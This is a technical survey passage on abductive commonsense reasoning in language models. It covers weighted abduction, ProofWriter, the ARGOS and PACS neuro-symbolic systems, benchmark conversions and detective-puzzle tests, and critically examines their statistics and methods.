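*Interpretation As Abduction* (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) gives a better argument for calling these problems abductive. It treats the text as the thing to be explained, so interpreting a text means finding the minimal explanation of why it would be true. The reader tries to prove the content of the text from what writer and reader both know, makes assumptions where the proof has gaps, and merges redundant descriptions where possible.

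When "professor" appears in one premise and "teacher" in another, the reader has an observation to explain, namely the writer's use of both words. The simplest explanation is often that they mean the same thing here. In fact, an annotator used different words to break the proof, but that explanation leads to the same rule. This also explains why a reader might accept a rule for one problem only, even though it is false in general.

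Altered FOLIO problems therefore require abduction when the reader has to work out what the writer meant. The remaining steps are deductive. The amount of abduction varies a lot between problems. For example, "husky animal" hardly needs interpreting, but "teacher" does.

### The cheapest interpretation

Hobbs and colleagues call their method weighted abduction. Each assumption has a cost, and the best interpretation is the one that completes the proof at the lowest total cost. Take the text "Ana's professor set a very hard exam. The next day, the teacher apologized." With invented costs, two interpretations compare as follows:

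| Who apologized? | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's professor | "The professor" and "the teacher" are the same person (3) | 3 |
| Somebody else | There is another teacher (8), who had something to apologize for (6) | 14 |

The first interpretation has the lower total, so the reader concludes that the professor apologized. Assuming that professors teach adds nothing to the total, because everyone knows they do. Suppose the text continues, "But the professor refused to forgive the teacher." The first interpretation would then have to assume that the professor refuses to forgive himself, which might add 20. Its total would rise to 23, and the reader would choose the second interpretation.

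There is a simple connection between costs and probabilities. If the cost of an assumption is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the assumptions are independent, then adding costs amounts to multiplying probabilities:

cost(A) + cost(B) = −log P(A) − log P(B) = −log [P(A) × P(B)].

With costs chosen this way, the lowest-cost set of assumptions is also the most probable. Every set that completes the proof entails the text, so P(E | H) in Bayes's theorem is 1 for all of them and only P(H) can differ. Weighted abduction therefore searches for the most probable explanation, as ART does.

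*A Prolog-Like Inference System For Computing Minimum-Cost Abductive Explanations In Natural-Language Interpretation* describes a program that computes such explanations. The paper also proposes that interpreting language calls for less specific assumptions than diagnosis does. A doctor wants to know which disease is making a patient cough, but a reader who learns that Ana has a pet should assume only that, even though the sentence would also be true if she had a spaniel.

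Costs could also help with true-or-false questions when commonsense is not perfectly consistent. One could find the lowest-cost proofs of Q and ¬Q, then give the answer whose proof has the lower cost. For Fido, the rule that husky animals are huskies might have a cost of 1, and it leads to "false". To prove "true", the reader would have to assume outright that a cat called Fido is a husky animal, which might have a cost of 15. One could still add Q itself as an assumption, but its cost would be too high for that proof to be chosen.

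The costs are hard to set. If they are based on a language model's plausibility estimates, they will be only as good as those estimates.

### ProofWriter's missing facts

Tafjord and colleagues pose a version of the problem in which the conclusion to be proved is fixed in advance. The model receives a theory T, made up of facts and rules in simple English, and a statement Q that T does not entail. It must list every single fact f, other than Q itself, such that

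T ∧ f ⊢ Q.

If no single fact is enough, the right answer is "None".

In one example, the aim is to prove that Dave is rough. Two of the rules are that young people are smart and that smart people are rough. The printed answer lists two facts that would each complete the proof, that Dave is young and that Dave is smart. It seems to leave out a third fact, about Dave's color, which would make him smart by another rule. Tafjord and colleagues produced the answer key by having a program try every possible fact and check each with a theorem prover.

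This is closer to classical abduction than altered FOLIO is, because the model knows which conclusion it has to account for. However, the model doesn't have to choose the best explanation. Dave's youth and his intelligence are equally good answers, and it has to list both. Everyday knowledge doesn't help either, since a program generated the rules at random. The ARGOS paper decided against using ProofWriter for this reason, citing a rule that all red things are rough.

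The tasks compare as follows:

| Task | What the model receives | What it must find | Does plausibility matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Two observations and two hypotheses | The better explanation | Yes |
| FOLIO as published | Premises and a statement | Whether the statement is true, false or unknown | No |
| Altered FOLIO | Premises with a gap and a statement | Whether the statement is true or false | Yes, in filling the gap |
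| ProofWriter | Premises and an unproved conclusion | Every fact that would complete the proof | No |

Tafjord and colleagues trained T5, the older Google model, on this task. The version with 11 billion parameters gave exactly the right list for 93.5% of the problems in their harder test set. It found 98.7% of the facts that completed a one-step proof, but only 78.1% of those that completed a five-step proof. On hand-written rules about birds and electrical circuits, which were not in its training data, it gave the right list 83.5% of the time.

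Much newer models do far worse without such training. Salimi and colleagues gave 400 ProofWriter problems to eleven models, and the best, GPT-5.4, produced exactly the right list for only 21.5% of them. Part of the reason is that their test had more long proofs. Four- and five-step problems made up 40% of it, but only about 5% of the missing facts in the harder 2020 test completed proofs that long.

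Exact matching is also a harsh standard. Suppose that the key for Dave contains the two printed facts and a model lists those two and the one about his color. Its precision, the share of its answers that are in the key, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of the key that it found, is 1. A common measure called F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

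The model would get 80% by this measure and zero for exact match, even though all three of its facts complete the proof. GPT-5.4's F1 was 61.6%, which means many of its lists were partly right. It scored 99.6% on AbductionRules, a similar dataset where the model has to name only one missing fact. Current models can evidently find one fact that completes a short proof, but have much more trouble finding all such facts.

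## Searching for the missing knowledge: ARGOS and PACS

A person told that Fido is a cat and asked whether he is a husky animal supplies the missing rule without noticing. A computer has to find that rule among the many other things that are true of cats and dogs. Two systems from 2026 search for such rules by combining a language model, which contains a lot of everyday knowledge, with a logic solver, which makes no mistakes in deduction. ARGOS came out in January and PACS (Probabilistic Abductive CommonSense) in May. The four people who wrote the ARGOS paper also worked on PACS.

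### Why a solver gets stuck

Earlier systems used the language model only as a translator. In *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model turns a question into formulas and a solver does all the reasoning. On ProofWriter's five-step proofs, an older OpenAI model reached 99.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 80.1% with a chain of thought. However, if the formulas allow more than one solution, the solver can only classify the problem as ambiguous.

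Every altered FOLIO problem is ambiguous in this way, because the researchers kept only the ones whose proof no longer works. SatLM scored 43% on these problems in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, which is worse than guessing. The score was the same with three language models, so SatLM probably gave a fixed answer whenever the solver found no proof, and that answer was correct for 43% of the problems.

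Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-of-Thought*, noticed that knowledge can also disappear in translation. A similar system failed on one problem because its formulas left out that Harry is a person and that Walden is a book. Their remedy is to keep the original text and add more logic to it. A language model extracts the if-then statements, a program derives new ones from them, and the model translates these back into English and adds them to the prompt. The program uses three laws:

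- Double negation: "not not p" means p.
- Contraposition: "if p then q" means "if not q then not p".
- Transitivity: "if p then q" and "if q then r" give "if p then r".

In the Fido problem, these laws give the useful step "if something is a cat, it is not a husky". But they can't produce "every husky animal is a husky", because no premise mentions husky animals. Logic-of-Thought adds only statements that already follow from the text. On altered FOLIO, Logic-of-Thought scored 69% with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while plain self-consistency scored 71%.

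LLM-Tres, a 2024 system by Toroghi and colleagues, does add new knowledge. It tries every rule of the form "if p then q" in which p and q already occur in the problem, and a language model estimates how likely each rule is. Because these rules have only one condition, the search could find the rule about husky animals but not "if Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Cleo's sister, then Ann is Cleo's mother". On CLUTRR, a dataset of family puzzles that need such two-condition rules, LLM-Tres scored 51% to 53%.

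LLM-Tres also multiplies the probabilities of the rules in a proof, as if they were independent. Suppose a proof assumes that Fido is a pet and that he lives with people, each with a probability of 0.7. Nearly all pets live with people, so the probability of both is close to 0.7, but multiplying gives 0.49. The method can therefore reject a good proof because the proof splits one belief into two steps.

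### ARGOS and the arctic fox

ARGOS allows rules with up to two conditions, and their conclusions can be new to the problem. Since it can't try all of them, it uses the solver to decide where to look. Each round goes like this:

1. The solver tries to prove the claim and its negation. If it proves either, ARGOS stops.
2. Otherwise, the solver lists every simple fact that the premises already entail. This list is called the backbone.
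3. The language model judges the claim five times, with a chain of thought each time. If its answers are confident enough, ARGOS stops.
4. ARGOS picks one or two facts from the backbone and has the language model complete a rule that begins with them.
5. The model scores the rule for commonsense and for relevance. If it passes both tests, ARGOS adds it to the problem and starts the next round.

The backbone is useful because a rule yields its conclusion only when its conditions hold. "If the fox is hungry, it hunts" is true, but it doesn't help unless the text establishes that the fox is hungry. When the conditions come from the backbone, the rule's conclusion becomes a fact as soon as ARGOS adds the rule. ARGOS starts with the facts that share the most people or things with other facts. If six facts are about John and one is about Jane, it starts with the facts about John.

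The ARGOS paper illustrates the search with a text from a children's reading exercise. An arctic fox is brown in summer, and its coat turns white in winter. The claim is that the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The text doesn't discuss sunlight, so the solver is stuck. In a hypothetical run that uses only the solver, ARGOS adds three rules:

- If the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun.
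- If it reflects the sun, it doesn't absorb the sun.
- If it turns white in winter and doesn't absorb the sun, then white doesn't absorb the sun.

The last conclusion contradicts part of the claim, so the answer is "false". Each rule adds a fact to the backbone, and the next rule starts from that fact. The third rule is the weakest, since it generalizes from one fox to a whole color. ARGOS could have reached a shorter solution by adding "white doesn't absorb the sun" directly, because it allows rules with no conditions.

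The run also depends on the idea of reflecting, which isn't in the text. ARGOS can in principle introduce new ideas, but for every dataset except CLUTRR, the published prompt tells the model to complete the rule with a "known predicate" and lists the ones already in use. "Reflects" would not be on the list, so the model would have to ignore its instructions to find the first rule.

### Checking a rule

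To score a rule for commonsense, ARGOS shows it to the language model without the rest of the problem and asks whether it seems contradictory. It then compares the model's raw scores for the two possible replies, here called y for "Yes" and n for "No":

P(No) = eⁿ / (eʸ + eⁿ).

If y is 1 and n is 2, the rule's commonsense score, P(No), is about 0.73. For relevance, ARGOS also shows the model the premises and uses the probability of "Yes". A rule passes if both scores are above 0.3. This threshold is low enough that a rule can pass even when the model rates it as probably contradictory.

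Human reviewers checked 50 proposed rules for FOLIO and found that the commonsense test was right on 76% of them and the relevance test on 91%. The proof that different missing premises can't lead to opposite answers assumes that everything added is commonsense, but a test that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't guarantee this.

The relevance test also leaves out the claim. "If the fox turns white in winter, it is hard to see in the snow" is true and relevant to the text, so it would probably pass, but it doesn't help decide whether white absorbs the sun. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, the paper on PACS, notes that true but useless rules like this sometimes mislead the language model when ARGOS adds them to the prompt.

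### A vote with a falling threshold

The language model's five answers count in proportion to its confidence in them. The total for the most common answer a* is

c* = (1/5) × the sum of the confidences of the answers equal to a*.

Suppose that four chains of thought answer "false", with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the fifth answers "true". Then c* = 3.4/5 = 0.68. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each round, so ARGOS could not accept "false" until the fifth round, when the threshold reaches 0.6. If a helpful rule raised c* to 0.85, ARGOS could stop in the third round. ARGOS therefore runs fewer rounds of search on easy questions than on hard ones.

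The ARGOS paper gives an upper limit of 25 chains of thought per problem, on the grounds that one of two answers must get at least half the votes. But the votes are weighted by confidence, so the winning score can be lower than a half. For example, three of five votes with a confidence of 0.6 each give a score of only 0.36. Some CLUTRR problems took eight to ten rounds, or 40 to 50 chains. When the researchers limited ARGOS to 20 chains on these problems, its accuracy fell from 65% to 54%, compared with 40% for self-consistency. Across all problems, ARGOS averaged 18.4 chains, slightly fewer than the 20 that self-consistency used.

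### What ARGOS gains

The table compares ARGOS with self-consistency on the three datasets, with the paper's 95% intervals in brackets. Mistral 7B is another small open-weight model. All the questions are true/false.

| Dataset | Model | Self-consistency | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered FOLIO | Mistral 7B | 66% (65.5–66.4) | 70% (69.8–70.6) |
| Altered FOLIO | Llama 3 8B | 71% (70.1–71.7) | 81% (80.0–81.8) |
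| Altered FOLIO | Llama 3 70B | 77% (75.9–77.7) | 80% (78.8–80.5) |
| CosmosQA | Mistral 7B | 84% (82.9–84.3) | 84% (82.7–84.3) |
| CosmosQA | Llama 3 8B | 81% (79.7–81.3) | 83% (82.6–84.0) |
| CosmosQA | Llama 3 70B | 90% (89.9–91.1) | 90% (89.4–90.7) |
| QuAIL | Mistral 7B | 70% (67.9–71.0) | 82% (80.6–83.4) |
| QuAIL | Llama 3 8B | 68% (65.6–69.1) | 82% (80.7–83.4) |
| QuAIL | Llama 3 70B | 75% (72.4–75.6) | 80% (78.5–81.8) |

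The published intervals for FOLIO are much too narrow for 108 problems. With that many problems, the Wilson interval is about 73% to 87% for a score of 81%, and about 62% to 79% for a score of 71%. The published intervals probably measure how much the score varies on the same problems, as AbductionBench's do.

With Llama 3 8B, the ten-point gain on FOLIO amounts to about 11 problems. Whether luck could explain it depends on how often ARGOS and self-consistency disagreed. If ARGOS corrected 11 of self-consistency's wrong answers and got none of its right answers wrong, chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.1% of the time. If it corrected 20 and got 9 wrong, chance would do so about 6% of the time. The evidence from CLUTRR is stronger. On its 1,000 problems, ARGOS with Llama 3 70B changed 112 wrong answers to right ones and only 35 right answers to wrong ones.

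To see which parts of ARGOS matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested the rest on FOLIO with Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Accuracy on FOLIO |
|---|---|
| Full ARGOS | 81% |
| Without the relevance test | 80% |
| Without the commonsense test | 79% |
| Without either test | 79% |
| Without the backbone | 79% |
| Without the tests or the backbone | 76% |
| Self-consistency alone | 71% |
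| Without the language model's vote | 59% |

A two-point difference is about two problems, too few to show whether either test or the backbone helps. The vote clearly helps. Without it, the solver has to complete every proof alone, and accuracy falls by 22 points. So on FOLIO, the new rules seem to help mainly as hints for the language model. On CLUTRR, where the rules of family relations are strict, the solver does much better alone, with 72% accuracy compared with 76% for full ARGOS.

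The gains on QuAIL depend heavily on translation. ARGOS needs every question written as formulas, which FOLIO provides and QuAIL doesn't. The researchers had Claude Opus 4, which is much stronger than the models they tested, translate the QuAIL questions, and then removed the failed translations. When they kept the failures, ARGOS's score with Llama 3 8B fell from 82% to 73% on QuAIL and from 80% to 78% on FOLIO. The PACS paper reports a rerun of ARGOS with the same model that also scored 73% and 78%. In that rerun, self-consistency scored 70% on QuAIL, so ARGOS led by three points instead of fourteen.

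### When people disagree

ARGOS relies on one set of commonsense beliefs that everyone shares, while PACS allows for disagreement about, for example, whether a birthday guest who was given no instructions should bring a gift.

In an invented example, 62 of 100 people believe a birthday always calls for a gift, so they would judge the claim "the guest should take a gift" true. The other 38 believe that hosts who want gifts ask for them, so they would judge it false.

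PACS calls the share who conclude that the claim is true its abductive probability. If S is the text, c the claim and L(R) everything that a person R believes, then

AP(S, c) = E_R[1(S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c)].

The expression in square brackets is 1 if the person's beliefs and the text together entail the claim, and 0 otherwise. E_R means the average over people. Here the average is 62/100 = 0.62. Since that is more than half, the claim is "abductively true".

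This definition fits benchmarks whose answer keys come from crowdworkers, such as CosmosQA, but it fits questions of fact less well. If most people believed that white fur absorbs sunlight, the claim about the arctic fox would be abductively true even though the physics would be wrong.

### Sampling beliefs until they settle the question

PACS can't ask 100 people, so it has a language model produce beliefs as if it were drawing people at random. One sampled person might believe that birthdays call for gifts, and the next that they don't. If K samples give the belief sets L₁ to L_K, the estimate is the share of them that support the claim:

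(1/K) × Σ 1(S ∧ Lₖ ⊢ c).

If seven out of nine samples lead to taking a gift, the estimate is 0.78 and the answer is "true". Small samples can easily give the wrong answer when opinion is divided. With a true share of 0.62, nine independent samples would produce a majority for "false" about 23% of the time.

A person's complete beliefs wouldn't fit in a prompt, but most of them don't affect the answer. PACS samples one belief at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, and in theory stops as soon as the text and the sampled beliefs entail an answer. For example, if the belief that every birthday calls for a gift settles the question, PACS doesn't need to sample beliefs about cake. The PACS paper proves that stopping early gives the same probabilities as sampling the whole set, because in deduction further beliefs can't cancel a conclusion.

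The proof assumes that people hold their beliefs as strict, consistent rules. Most people who say a birthday always calls for a gift would make an exception for a host who has just given away all their possessions. Their rule is defeasible, so a later belief about the host could overturn the answer, and stopping early would miss that belief.

The program also departs from the theory by saving a line of reasoning when the language model writes "Final Answer". This can happen before the solver has a proof, so some of the votes may be guesses.

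### Choosing the next step

A language model can produce many true statements about birthdays that have nothing to do with gifts. To keep the search short, PACS generates several possible next steps, has the model translate each into logic, and keeps the ones with the lowest scores. The score is

score = W × (v − b) + 1,

where v is the number of basic statements in the problem, b is the number that are already settled as true or false, and W is the number of combinations of true and false that are still possible.

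For the party, take five statements. Two are settled: it is a birthday, and the host gave no instructions. Three are open: the host expects gifts, the guest should take one, and there will be cake. Three open statements allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the score starts at 8 × 3 + 1 = 25. Some possible first steps compare as follows:

| Possible step | Combinations left | Open statements | Score |
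|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts expect gifts on birthdays | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| If there is cake, the host expects gifts | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| There is always cake on birthdays | 4 | 2 | 9 |

PACS would choose the first step over the second because it rules out more. If the next step were "a guest should take a gift if the host expects one", two combinations and one open statement would remain, for a score of 3. That would settle the claim, even though the question about the cake would still be open.

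However, the step about cake scores as well as the step about gifts, even though it contributes nothing to the answer, because the score measures only how much a step narrows the possibilities. The score is a rough proxy for the number of steps still needed, since in the worst case each step settles one statement. The PACS paper derives it by assuming all remaining combinations are equally likely, which it acknowledges is unrealistic.

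The search also affects whose beliefs get counted. In the theory, PACS chooses which subject to consider next and draws a belief about it at random, but the program draws several beliefs and keeps the ones that narrow the possibilities most. This tends to overrepresent people with firm rules, such as "birthdays always call for gifts", compared with people who think it depends on the host. The saved lines of reasoning also often share their early steps, so seven votes for taking a gift may all come from one sampled belief.

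Even without these problems, a language model's samples may not match what people believe. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each of 210 everyday inferences. People's answers varied, and none of the eight reasoning models tested reproduced their spread. PACS doesn't need to reproduce the spread, only to find which side the majority is on. But it has been compared only with answer keys, so its percentages can't yet be taken as estimates of how many people would agree.

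### What PACS gains

The PACS results again come from true/false questions. The brackets give the paper's intervals for PACS. The intervals for the other two methods are about as wide, three or four points either way.

| Dataset | Model | Self-consistency | ARGOS, rerun | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered FOLIO | Llama 3 8B | 71% | 78% | 82% (79–85) |
| Altered FOLIO | Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 80% | 88% (85–91) |
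| CosmosQA | Llama 3 8B | 80% | 82% | 82% (78–85) |
| CosmosQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 90% | 91% (88–93) |
| QuAIL | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 73% | 80% (76–84) |
| QuAIL | Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 80% | 84% (81–87) |

PACS beats self-consistency by 9 to 11 points on FOLIO and QuAIL, and the gain is about the same for the bigger and smaller models. On CosmosQA it gains only one or two points, well within the margin of error. The PACS paper suggests that CosmosQA's questions need fewer steps and reports that the Llama models made more translation mistakes on them.

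The FOLIO intervals may still be too narrow. Self-consistency, Logic-of-Thought and LLM-Tres have the same rounded FOLIO scores in both papers, which suggests that PACS used the same 108 problems. If so, the Wilson interval for 82% runs from about 74% to 88%.

Unlike the ARGOS paper, the PACS paper doesn't test the system with parts removed one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the score. The closest comparison is with If-Beam, which also keeps the best few steps at each stage but judges them by whether their wording is new and informative. With Llama 3 8B, PACS scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QuAIL, while If-Beam scored 74% on both. This is some evidence for judging steps by their logic, but PACS also reaches its final answer differently, by taking a majority vote of all the finished lines of reasoning.

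The paper's other evidence is that PACS rarely misses the right answer in every sample. With Llama 3 8B, all of its samples were wrong on only 3% of FOLIO problems, compared with 6% for self-consistency. But there are only two possible answers, and 20 random guesses would almost always include both. A low figure therefore shows that the samples varied, not that they represent reasonable disagreements.

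Neither paper tests the strongest models of 2026. The most capable model in either is GPT-OSS-120B. With self-consistency, it scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QuAIL, the same as PACS with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The ARGOS researchers excluded closed models because the method needs the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No". PACS is difficult to use with models that sketch out all their reasoning before they begin the answer, because it needs to intervene after each step. A search might add little to a model that already supplies the missing knowledge, as the small gains on CosmosQA suggest.

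### From four options to true or false

CosmosQA and QuAIL are multiple-choice datasets, but both papers convert them by turning one answer option into a claim to be judged true or false. Guessing therefore scores 50% instead of 25%. PACS's best score on QuAIL is 84%, while RoBERTa scored 73.3% on four-option questions in 2021. Correcting for guessing narrows the gap from about 11 points to about 4, with PACS at 68% and RoBERTa at about 64%.

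Even 50% may be too low a baseline. SatLM scored 35% on CosmosQA with all three language models. If it did give a fixed answer whenever it was stuck, that answer was correct for about 35% of the questions, and always giving the opposite answer would have scored about 65%.

The conversion also changes what a model has to judge. In the CosmosQA question about the kitchen cupboards, making room for more food was the best of the listed reasons, even if its probability was only 0.3. A model that sees all the options can choose it by comparing them. If the model sees only the claim "the blogger cleaned the cupboards to make room for more food", it could sensibly call the claim false because the blogger more likely had some other reason, but the answer key would mark that wrong.

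The PACS and ARGOS papers differ on how the false claims were made. According to the PACS paper, the researchers randomly picked either the right answer or a wrong one as the claim and labeled it true or false. The main text of the ARGOS paper describes a similar method, but its appendix describes taking the false claims from questions where "None of the above" is correct and using one of the other options as the claim.

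This difference matters because Huang and colleagues created those questions from ones that their checkers had found too easy. Under the appendix's method, the false claims would come from easier questions than the true ones. With random selection, roughly one false claim in five would be "None of the above", which is a wrong option in about two thirds of CosmosQA questions and makes no sense as a claim on its own. Neither paper mentions removing such cases.

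The ARGOS appendix describes the conversion of QuAIL as identical to that of CosmosQA. QuAIL's nearest equivalent to "None of the above" is "not enough information". If the researchers treated the two answers alike, the false claims came from unanswerable questions, and "John's brother is called Tom" was labeled false only because the text doesn't name the brother. The claim that the hunters burned Ranur's body would also be labeled false, although a reader who suspects the bite was contagious has reason to think it the most likely outcome. In FOLIO, both claims would be labeled "unknown".

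Random selection would not avoid this either, unless the researchers excluded the unanswerable questions. These make up a ninth of QuAIL, so about one in nine false claims would be something the text leaves open. The papers don't make clear which method produced the questions that the models answered, so a high score on converted QuAIL could partly reflect skill at noticing that a text doesn't support a claim, rather than abduction.

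Rogers and colleagues picked QuAIL's texts by hand so that they would make sense on their own. The ARGOS paper, however, describes the texts as coming mainly from scraped wiki and forum pages, often with stray timestamps or formatting code, and often hard to understand without the rest of the page. It presents its gains on QuAIL as evidence that the system copes with messy, ambiguous text. That interpretation is doubtful if the texts were chosen to be clear.

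### "Because" in a formula

Turning an explanation into a logical claim can also remove the link between the reason and what it explains. The arctic fox claim is that the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. ARGOS rejects it by showing that white doesn't absorb the sun, without using the better explanation, camouflage. If the claim had been that the coat turns white because snow is cold, every part of it would have been true, and the solver would have had no grounds for rejecting it.

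An example in the PACS paper shows what can go wrong. A parent doesn't walk their daughter to the bus stop, and the proposed reason is that she is getting old enough to go without supervision. The formula for this claim is

old enough → walks alone,

and the premises already include the fact that she walks alone. In classical logic, "if p then q" is true whenever q is true. The solver could therefore prove the claim immediately, with no knowledge of children at all. It could prove "she has won the lottery → walks alone" just as easily.

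The language model doesn't detect this and derives its answer in several steps. One step is that children become independent as they get older, which the model translates in the reverse direction, as "if she is independent, she is getting older". The final answer, "true", is correct, and the explanation is sensible. But the formula doesn't test whether the daughter's age explains why she walks alone, so the solver's agreement is no evidence that it does.

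## Why several plausible steps differ from several steps of proof

The Fido problem takes several steps, but only one is open to doubt. Once the reader accepts that every husky animal is a husky, the rest is proof. A valid step never leads from true statements to a false one, so a proof is as reliable as its premises, however long it is. If the husky rule has a probability of 0.9 and the printed premises are true, the answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

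In a chain of plausible steps, each step can fail. Suppose a conclusion rests on five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

and with ten steps it is about 0.35. The conclusion could still be true if a step failed, but the chain would no longer be a reason to believe it.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying 0.9 by itself is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose all five statements come from one witness, who is either right about everything or wrong about everything. If the witness has a 0.9 chance of being right, the probability that all five statements are true is 0.9, not 0.59.

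Dependence can also lower the probability. If one egg in a box of ten is rotten, each egg has a 0.9 chance of being fresh, but if a cook takes five, the chance that all five are fresh is only 0.5. When five statements each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all are true can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9.

The correct method is to judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

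P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

For the eggs, this gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.5. PACS follows this method in principle, but *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* points out that LLM-Tres does not.

### The sprinkler and the rain

Some plausible steps don't form a chain at all. A standard example has two rules:

- If the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet.
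- If the grass is wet, it rained.

Each rule is plausible alone, but together they seem to show that if the sprinkler was on, it rained. A logic solver given these two rules and the fact that the sprinkler was on would prove that it rained.

Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights, that the sprinkler runs on 5% of nights regardless of the weather, and that nothing else wets the grass. The grass is then wet on 33.5% of mornings, and the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.30 / 0.335 ≈ 0.90. A running sprinkler always wets the grass, and wet grass means rain with probability 0.90, so multiplying the two suggests a 0.90 chance of rain on a night when the sprinkler ran. But the sprinkler runs independently of the weather, so the actual chance is still 0.30.

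The second rule works only because rain is the usual cause of wet grass. The first rule supplies a different cause, which removes the reason to infer rain. Steps that all run from cause to effect usually chain much better. For example, rain makes the grass wet, and wet grass makes shoes wet, so rain makes shoes wet.

The same example shows how one new fact can reverse a plausible conclusion. Someone who sees wet grass should think that it probably rained. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on all night, the probability of rain falls from 0.90 to 0.30. If they also notice that the street is wet, rain becomes likely again. Because new facts can overturn it, the conclusion that it rained is defeasible, unlike the proof that Fido is not a husky.

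A good abductive reasoner should therefore keep checking its conclusion as evidence arrives. AbductionBench tests this in its one passive dataset, where the model reads 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and names the group responsible after each turn. Salimi and colleagues found that the model named the same group every time in 78.5% of the 400 cases. Only seven cases went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

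Keeping the same answer is fine if it is right, but the average final score was only 19.8%, so the model gave the same wrong answer at every turn in at least 235 of the 400 cases. Some of these failures may come from the model's limited knowledge of hacking groups rather than a tendency to keep its first answer.

### How many steps do the benchmarks need?

PACS and If-Beam, the other search method in the PACS paper, both record how many steps they take to reach an answer. With Llama 3 8B, the averages were:

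| Dataset | PACS | If-Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Altered FOLIO | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| QuAIL | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| CosmosQA | 3.7 | 5.4 |

These figures show how many steps the systems took, which may be more or fewer than the questions require. If-Beam used two more steps than PACS on the same FOLIO problems, so at least some of its steps were probably unnecessary. A path can also be too short, because the language model sometimes guesses before finishing the proof.

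The averages only weakly support the PACS paper's suggestion that CosmosQA's questions are simpler and need fewer steps. PACS's paths were less than half a step shorter on CosmosQA than on QuAIL, and If-Beam's were slightly longer on CosmosQA.

ARGOS's results suggest that QuAIL also needs few steps. In a sample of 100 questions, ARGOS usually stopped after a few rounds, and *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* concludes that a small number of well-chosen rules is enough to solve QuAIL's problems. ARGOS also stopped early on CosmosQA. However, it stops as soon as confidence in the language model's vote is high enough, and the model may take several steps inside each chain of thought, so the number of added rules is a lower limit on the number of steps.

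The kind of step matters as much as the number. An altered FOLIO problem is multi-step, but most of its steps are deductive, with one or two gaps that need everyday knowledge. In CosmosQA and QuAIL, more of the steps are plausible inferences, but each question needs few steps. The question about the blogger's headache, for example, needs two. ART usually needs one explanation to fill one gap. None of these benchmarks shows whether a model can keep track of a long series of uncertain inferences.

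### Detective puzzles

Detective stories are a closer test of this. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) collects 191 puzzles from the website 5 Minute Mystery. The puzzles average about 1,200 words, and most offer four or five possible answers, usually suspects. According to the website's guidelines, children aged about 11 to 14 should be able to read the stories.

AbductionBench reprints a puzzle in which someone has stolen an autographed second base from a school's display case. The suspects are a coach and three others. The thief is one of these suspects, Mary Thornton, who got the principal's keys, reopened the case after the others had left, and was wearing an oversized sweater that could have hidden the base.

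No single clue proves this, and the clues don't form a chain. Each one supports the same conclusion separately, so together they make it more certain instead of less. Suppose that the four suspects are equally likely at first, which makes the odds 1 to 3 that Mary did it. Suppose also that each of three clues is three times as likely if she did it as if somebody else did, and that the clues are independent once we know who did it. Then:

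odds = (1/3) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9,

or 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Three clues that would each be weak alone have made a strong case. But independence matters here too. Mary needed the keys to open the case, so anyone who already knows that she opened it learns little from the keys.

Putting too much weight on one clue can lead to the wrong suspect. In another puzzle, somebody takes a signed book and leaves a note in chapter 16. In one attempt, GPT-5.6-Luna named Rusty as the culprit because he was attached to the book and knew that this chapter was important, and it interpreted the later evidence to fit. The culprit was Uncle Ezra, a practical joker who had hidden the book himself and had already staged one fake theft. In another attempt, the model combined these facts and correctly named Ezra.

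People find the puzzles hard. Visitors to the website had tried each one about 2,000 times on average, and 47% of first attempts were correct, compared with about 24% for guessing. The ten best solvers averaged between 80% and 90%. Del and Fishel acknowledge that some puzzles may be badly defined, and that on the hardest ones people's best explanation may differ from the puzzle writer's. An answer marked wrong could then be as reasonable as the one marked right, as in some CosmosQA questions.

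In Del and Fishel's tests, GPT-4 scored 27% when it answered directly, 38% when it wrote a chain of thought first, and 83% when the prompt included the author's solution, which explains who did it and why. GPT-4 could therefore usually recognize the culprit after reading the explanation but rarely worked out the explanation itself.

Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the test. GPT-5.4 scored 42.9% in Salimi and colleagues' survey, *Wiring the 'Why'*, when prompted for a direct answer. The best score in AbductionBench was 73.3%, but AbductionBench used only 50 of the puzzles, so the Wilson interval runs from about 60% to 84%. That score is clearly above the average person's, but the interval is too wide to show whether it is below the best solvers' scores.

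Jev, which writes no text, scored 36.0% on these puzzles, 37 points behind the best language model. On ART, it had come within eight points of the best language model. Combining many clues from a long text seems to require an ability that isn't needed to choose between two short explanations.

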